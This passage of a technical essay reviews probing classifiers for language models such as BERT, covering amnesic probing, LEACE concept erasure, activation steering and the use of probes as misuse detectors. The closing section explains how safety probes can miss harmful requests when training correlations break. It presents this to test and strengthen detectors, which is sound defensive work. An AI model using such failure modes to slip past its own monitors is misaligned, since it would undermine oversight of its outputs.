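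The controls rule out position as a shortcut, but they don't rule out every other shortcut. For example, vectors at the same position can come from different words, and a probe might learn that some words are more likely to accompany a recovering vector. Testing this would take another control that shuffles labels among occurrences of the same word.

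## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe that passes every control still shows only that a model's vectors encode a property. The model uses that property only if removing it would change the model's output. Researchers train the probe after the model, so, as Belinkov points out, nothing in the procedure connects the probe to the model's predictions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 with cataloguing much of what models' vectors contain, but warn that researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from it.

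### Behaviour that seems to contradict the probes

Rogers and colleagues cited two findings that are hard to reconcile with BERT's high probe scores. They reported that BERT seemed unaffected by shuffled words and missing subjects or objects, and that it was sensitive to new names in a coreference task. The original papers support weaker claims than these.

In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) had BERT fill in the last word of short texts. In one, a man scores a touchdown and the text ends with "a good game of", so the expected word is "football". Shuffling the first sentence cut BERT-large's accuracy from 35.3 to 17.4 percent and BERT-base's from 23.5 to 14.1 percent. There were only 34 texts, so BERT-large went from 12 correct answers to about six. Many of the answers that stayed correct depended on one distinctive word, such as "touchdown". Ettinger concluded that BERT uses word order.

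Another test used 88 sentences such as "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had", where the expected next word is "served". Replacing either the subject or the object with a vague word like "other" or "one" lowered BERT-base's accuracy only from 14.8 to 12.5 percent, a difference of two sentences. But BERT-large's accuracy fell from 13.6 percent to 6.8 percent when the subject was replaced and to 5.7 percent when the object was. The claim roughly holds for BERT-base but not for BERT-large.

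Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) give better evidence in *Out of Order* that models can ignore word order. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a related model on six tasks with two possible labels, selected examples that the classifiers got right, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five tasks, 76 to 89 percent of the labels stayed correct. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the models lost between a fifth and half of their advantage over guessing. On the sixth task, judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, accuracy fell to 51 percent. BERT's lower layers encode word order, but the classifiers apparently relied on it much less when a few keywords were enough.

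The claim about names comes from *What's in a Name?* (2020), which tested a BERT model that groups expressions referring to the same person. In each of 210 documents, the researchers replaced one person's name throughout, trying 50 different names. Only 13 percent of the documents kept the same groupings with all 50 names. The widely repeated figure of 85 percent therefore describes documents in which at least one replacement changed the groupings, not the share of all predictions that changed. Replacing names lowered the score of a BERT model for answering questions only from 82.0 to 81.9.

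The model's coreference score for the renamed people ranged from 60.9 with the worst names to 87.9 with the best. In one document, changing the ambassador Chris Hill's name to "Sam Rusnock" made the model confuse him with Newt Gingrich. A probe may correctly label both "Chris Hill" and "Sam Rusnock" as people, but the model's decision depended on more than that label.

### Encoding a property that cannot help

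In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested whether a model encodes properties that are useless for its task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The properties were the tense of the main verb and whether the subject and the direct object were singular or plural.

For each property, the researchers trained models on sentence pairs in which both sentences had the same value. If every main verb is in the past tense, for example, its tense can't help a model choose between the three answers. They trained other models on equally large random samples of the full data, in which the properties varied, and probed both sets of models. The models were older than BERT. Some added up word embeddings, and others were recurrent networks.

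The table shows the probes' accuracy on a recurrent network that read the text in both directions and averaged its vectors. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Property | Property varied | Property constant | Varied, new embeddings | Constant, new embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

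Making the property useless for the task hardly affected the probes' accuracy. The probes could not have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that revealed the property in the test sentences did not appear in their training data. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word embeddings that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random embeddings instead, accuracy fell sharply but stayed above 50 percent.

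The training data were not perfectly controlled. Automatic rules assigned the properties, and their tense labels matched existing ones only 89 percent of the time. A sentence could also contain verbs in a different tense from its main verb, so some information about tense might still have been useful.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial strings of letters. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, either "a" or "b". In half of the strings, chosen at random, the researchers inserted a later "c" that didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" much more often than chance. Networks with smaller vectors encoded it less clearly but did the main task just as well, so spare capacity may be one reason models keep information they don't need.

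### Amnesic probing

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to remove it and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They first trained a linear probe to predict the property. The probe's weights define one or more directions in the space of vectors, and a projection removes them. For a direction $w$ of length 1, a vector $h$ becomes

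$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

If $w$ is (1, 0) and $h$ is (3, 4), the dot product is 3. Subtracting 3 times (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), so the first number no longer carries any information.

A probe may still be able to read the property from other directions, so the software trains a new probe on the projected vectors and removes its directions too. It repeats this until a probe does no more than one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label. The rest of the model then predicts words from the altered vectors.

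Removing many directions can harm a model no matter what they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions, and counted only the damage beyond this control as evidence that BERT used the property. The table shows results for the last layer of BERT-base when the input included the word to be predicted. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly.

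| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
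| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance, possibly because BERT had already used it in earlier layers. Removing information about parts of speech or named entities hurt performance much more than the random control did.

The evidence that BERT uses dependency links is weak, although the paper lists them among the important properties. Removing the information about them left only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions as a control did almost as much harm. When BERT had to predict masked words, both kinds of removal reduced its accuracy to 4.7 percent, so by the paper's own standard this test gave no evidence that BERT uses the links.

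BERT's mistakes are more convincing evidence that it used parts of speech than its drop in accuracy. After the removal of information about basic parts of speech, its accuracy on masked determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 percent, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. Such mistakes would be expected from a model that could no longer distinguish parts of speech.

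Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, and the number of directions removed also varied widely. Belinkov reviews studies with conflicting results. One found that features with high probe scores did not necessarily matter when researchers fine-tuned the model. Another found that the model's predictions were more likely to be consistent with a property when it was easier to extract, as measured by description length.

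Amnesic probing also complicates the claim that BERT processes parts of speech in its early layers. Elazar and colleagues removed information about basic parts of speech from one layer at a time and let the later layers run as usual. When the words were visible, as in the original layer studies, removal did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points. When the words were masked, it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12.

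The early layers may still use parts of speech when the words are visible. Removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered the scores of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Those later layers had largely restored the information, which could hide the effect of removing it.

### What removal can damage

A probe may rely on features that are only correlated with the property, and removing the probe's directions then damages those features too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on correlated features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A linear classifier trained to separate two classes by the widest possible margin will also use a correlated feature if it helps with the examples closest to the boundary.

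For example, suppose the first number in a vector encodes a person's gender and the second encodes their profession. A classifier predicts "doctor" if the second number is positive and "nurse" if it is negative, and ignores the first. Removing the true gender direction, (1, 0), turns the vector (2, 1) into (0, 1), and the prediction is still "doctor". But if most of the doctors in the data are men, the gender probe might learn the direction (0.8, 0.6) instead. Its dot product with (2, 1) is 2.2, so the projection leaves

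$$(2, 1) - 2.2 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.24, -0.32)$$

The prediction changes to "nurse", and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender.

Kumar and colleagues found this problem in real classifiers based on RoBERTa. One classifier detected whether one sentence contradicted another, and the property to be removed was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They kept this property constant in the training data so that the classifier would not learn to use it, and removing it should therefore have had no effect. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing.

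Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that the classifier used negation. The random-direction control would not necessarily have revealed the mistake, because random directions are less likely than the probe's directions to coincide with the features for contradiction. Stopping the removal early can also leave a classifier more dependent on the unwanted property than it was at the start, as happened to some classifiers after several rounds in a test with artificial data.

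Linear removal can also leave a property readable by nonlinear methods. Suppose a number in the vector is −1 or 1 for nouns, equally often, and 0 for verbs. Both averages are 0, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from it, but a small neural network could tell nouns from verbs perfectly. BERT's later layers are nonlinear too, so they might still use the property. If removal has no effect, the model may not depend on the property, or it may use a form of it that the linear probe couldn't detect.

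The altered vectors may also be unlike any that the model normally processes. Repeated projections shorten them, and the later layers were never trained on vectors with hundreds of directions missing. The model's errors could then come from the unfamiliar input, much as deleting words can mislead a classifier in tests of word scores. The random control only partly accounts for this, because random directions may matter less to the model than the ones a probe selects.

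### Erasing a property with a formula

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs no repeated probing. The paper proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing useful about a property, under the usual training objectives, exactly when every class has the same average vector. If half the words are nouns with an average of (3, 4) and half are verbs with an average of (1, 4), both averages should become (2, 4). The method finds the smallest change that achieves this:

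$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. The matrix $W$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part correlated with the labels, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original vector.

With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT-base. The older method, used by Elazar and colleagues, removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict tags better than by always choosing the most common one. Removing tags with LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and the most at layer 11. This agrees with what Elazar and colleagues found for visible words, but in the new experiment the older method had its greatest effect at layer 6. The layer that seems most important can therefore depend on the removal method and other details of the experiment.

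Because LEACE changes so little, researchers can apply it to every layer of a model. *LEACE* did this with generative models and measured how many bits they needed to encode each byte of text, where fewer is better. Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 30B raised the figure from 0.62 to 1.96, while removing random directions left it at 0.62. A less precise method raised it to 3.16, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

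Even LEACE may remove too much. For Pythia 6.9B, the figure rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits for a baseline that uses only how common each token is. Losing only part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than that baseline. LEACE also has to remove everything that is linearly correlated with the labels, including the kind of features that Kumar and colleagues described. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) still uses LEACE as its main method, but also examines a later variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the correlation between the vectors and the labels of the model's main task.

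### Changing a model's answers

Researchers can also push a model's vectors towards a property instead of removing it. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this after using probes to identify which vectors from a model's written reasoning would produce a correct answer in a second run. For each question, they averaged the vectors that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They then asked the model to answer without written reasoning and, just before it began, turned its last vector to point in the resulting direction. They kept the vector's length the same to avoid disrupting the model.

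Across 25 tasks, accuracy rose from 46 to 85 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52 to 86 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B. With written reasoning, the models had scored 69 and 77 percent. Turning the vector instead towards the average of the failed ones reduced accuracy to 9 and 16 percent.

These directions clearly affected the models' answers, but that does not show that the models use what the probes detected. The researchers chose the successful vectors by checking them against the correct answers, so each direction may only encode the answer to its own question. The probes worked on questions outside their training data, so they must have relied on something that different questions have in common. Averaging the directions for all the questions in a task should capture what the questions share, but accuracy with the average direction was 46 percent for Llama and 50 percent for Qwen, no better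 than without the change.

Changing the vectors could also have a large effect where the probe did poorly. On questions about what caused an event, the probe for Qwen was barely better than chance, but the question-specific directions raised accuracy from 56 to 86 percent.

### Probes as detectors

A probe used only as a detector doesn't have to find information that the model uses. Google's probes for detecting misuse of Gemini, for example, are useful if they reliably flag harmful requests. They can even rely on a feature that is only correlated with misuse, as long as the correlation holds wherever they are used. Someone who offers a probe as an explanation also has to show that it detects the property itself and that the property affects the model's output.

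A probe used as a detector can fail when a correlation in its training data no longer holds. Suppose a company trains a probe to flag requests for help with fraud, and most of the fraudulent requests in its training data mention banks. The probe may learn to detect banking as well as fraud. It could then flag ordinary questions about mortgages and miss a scam involving concert tickets. As with the newsgroup classifier, test data from the same source would not reveal the problem.

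The probes of Mehrafarin and Konstas performed worse on tasks they weren't trained on. For Llama, their average ROC-AUC was 0.84 on new questions from the training task, 0.71 on other tasks with the same type of reasoning, and 0.65 on tasks with a different type. They did better than chance on nearly all the new tasks, but a detector with a score of 0.65 would miss many cases or raise many false alarms.

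If the model encodes a property without needing it, an updated version may not encode it in the same way, so the developer should test the probe again after every update.

Kumar and colleagues suggest testing a classifier separately on examples that break the suspected correlation. For the fraud detector, these would be harmless requests that mention banks and fraudulent ones that don't. The developer then compares its accuracy with that of a probe trained on data where banking can't serve as a clue, for example because every request mentions a bank. If the original probe gets 60 percent of these examples right and the comparison probe gets 80 percent, the score for reliance on the wrong clue is $|1 - 60/80| = 0.25$. A score of 0 would mean the two did equally well.
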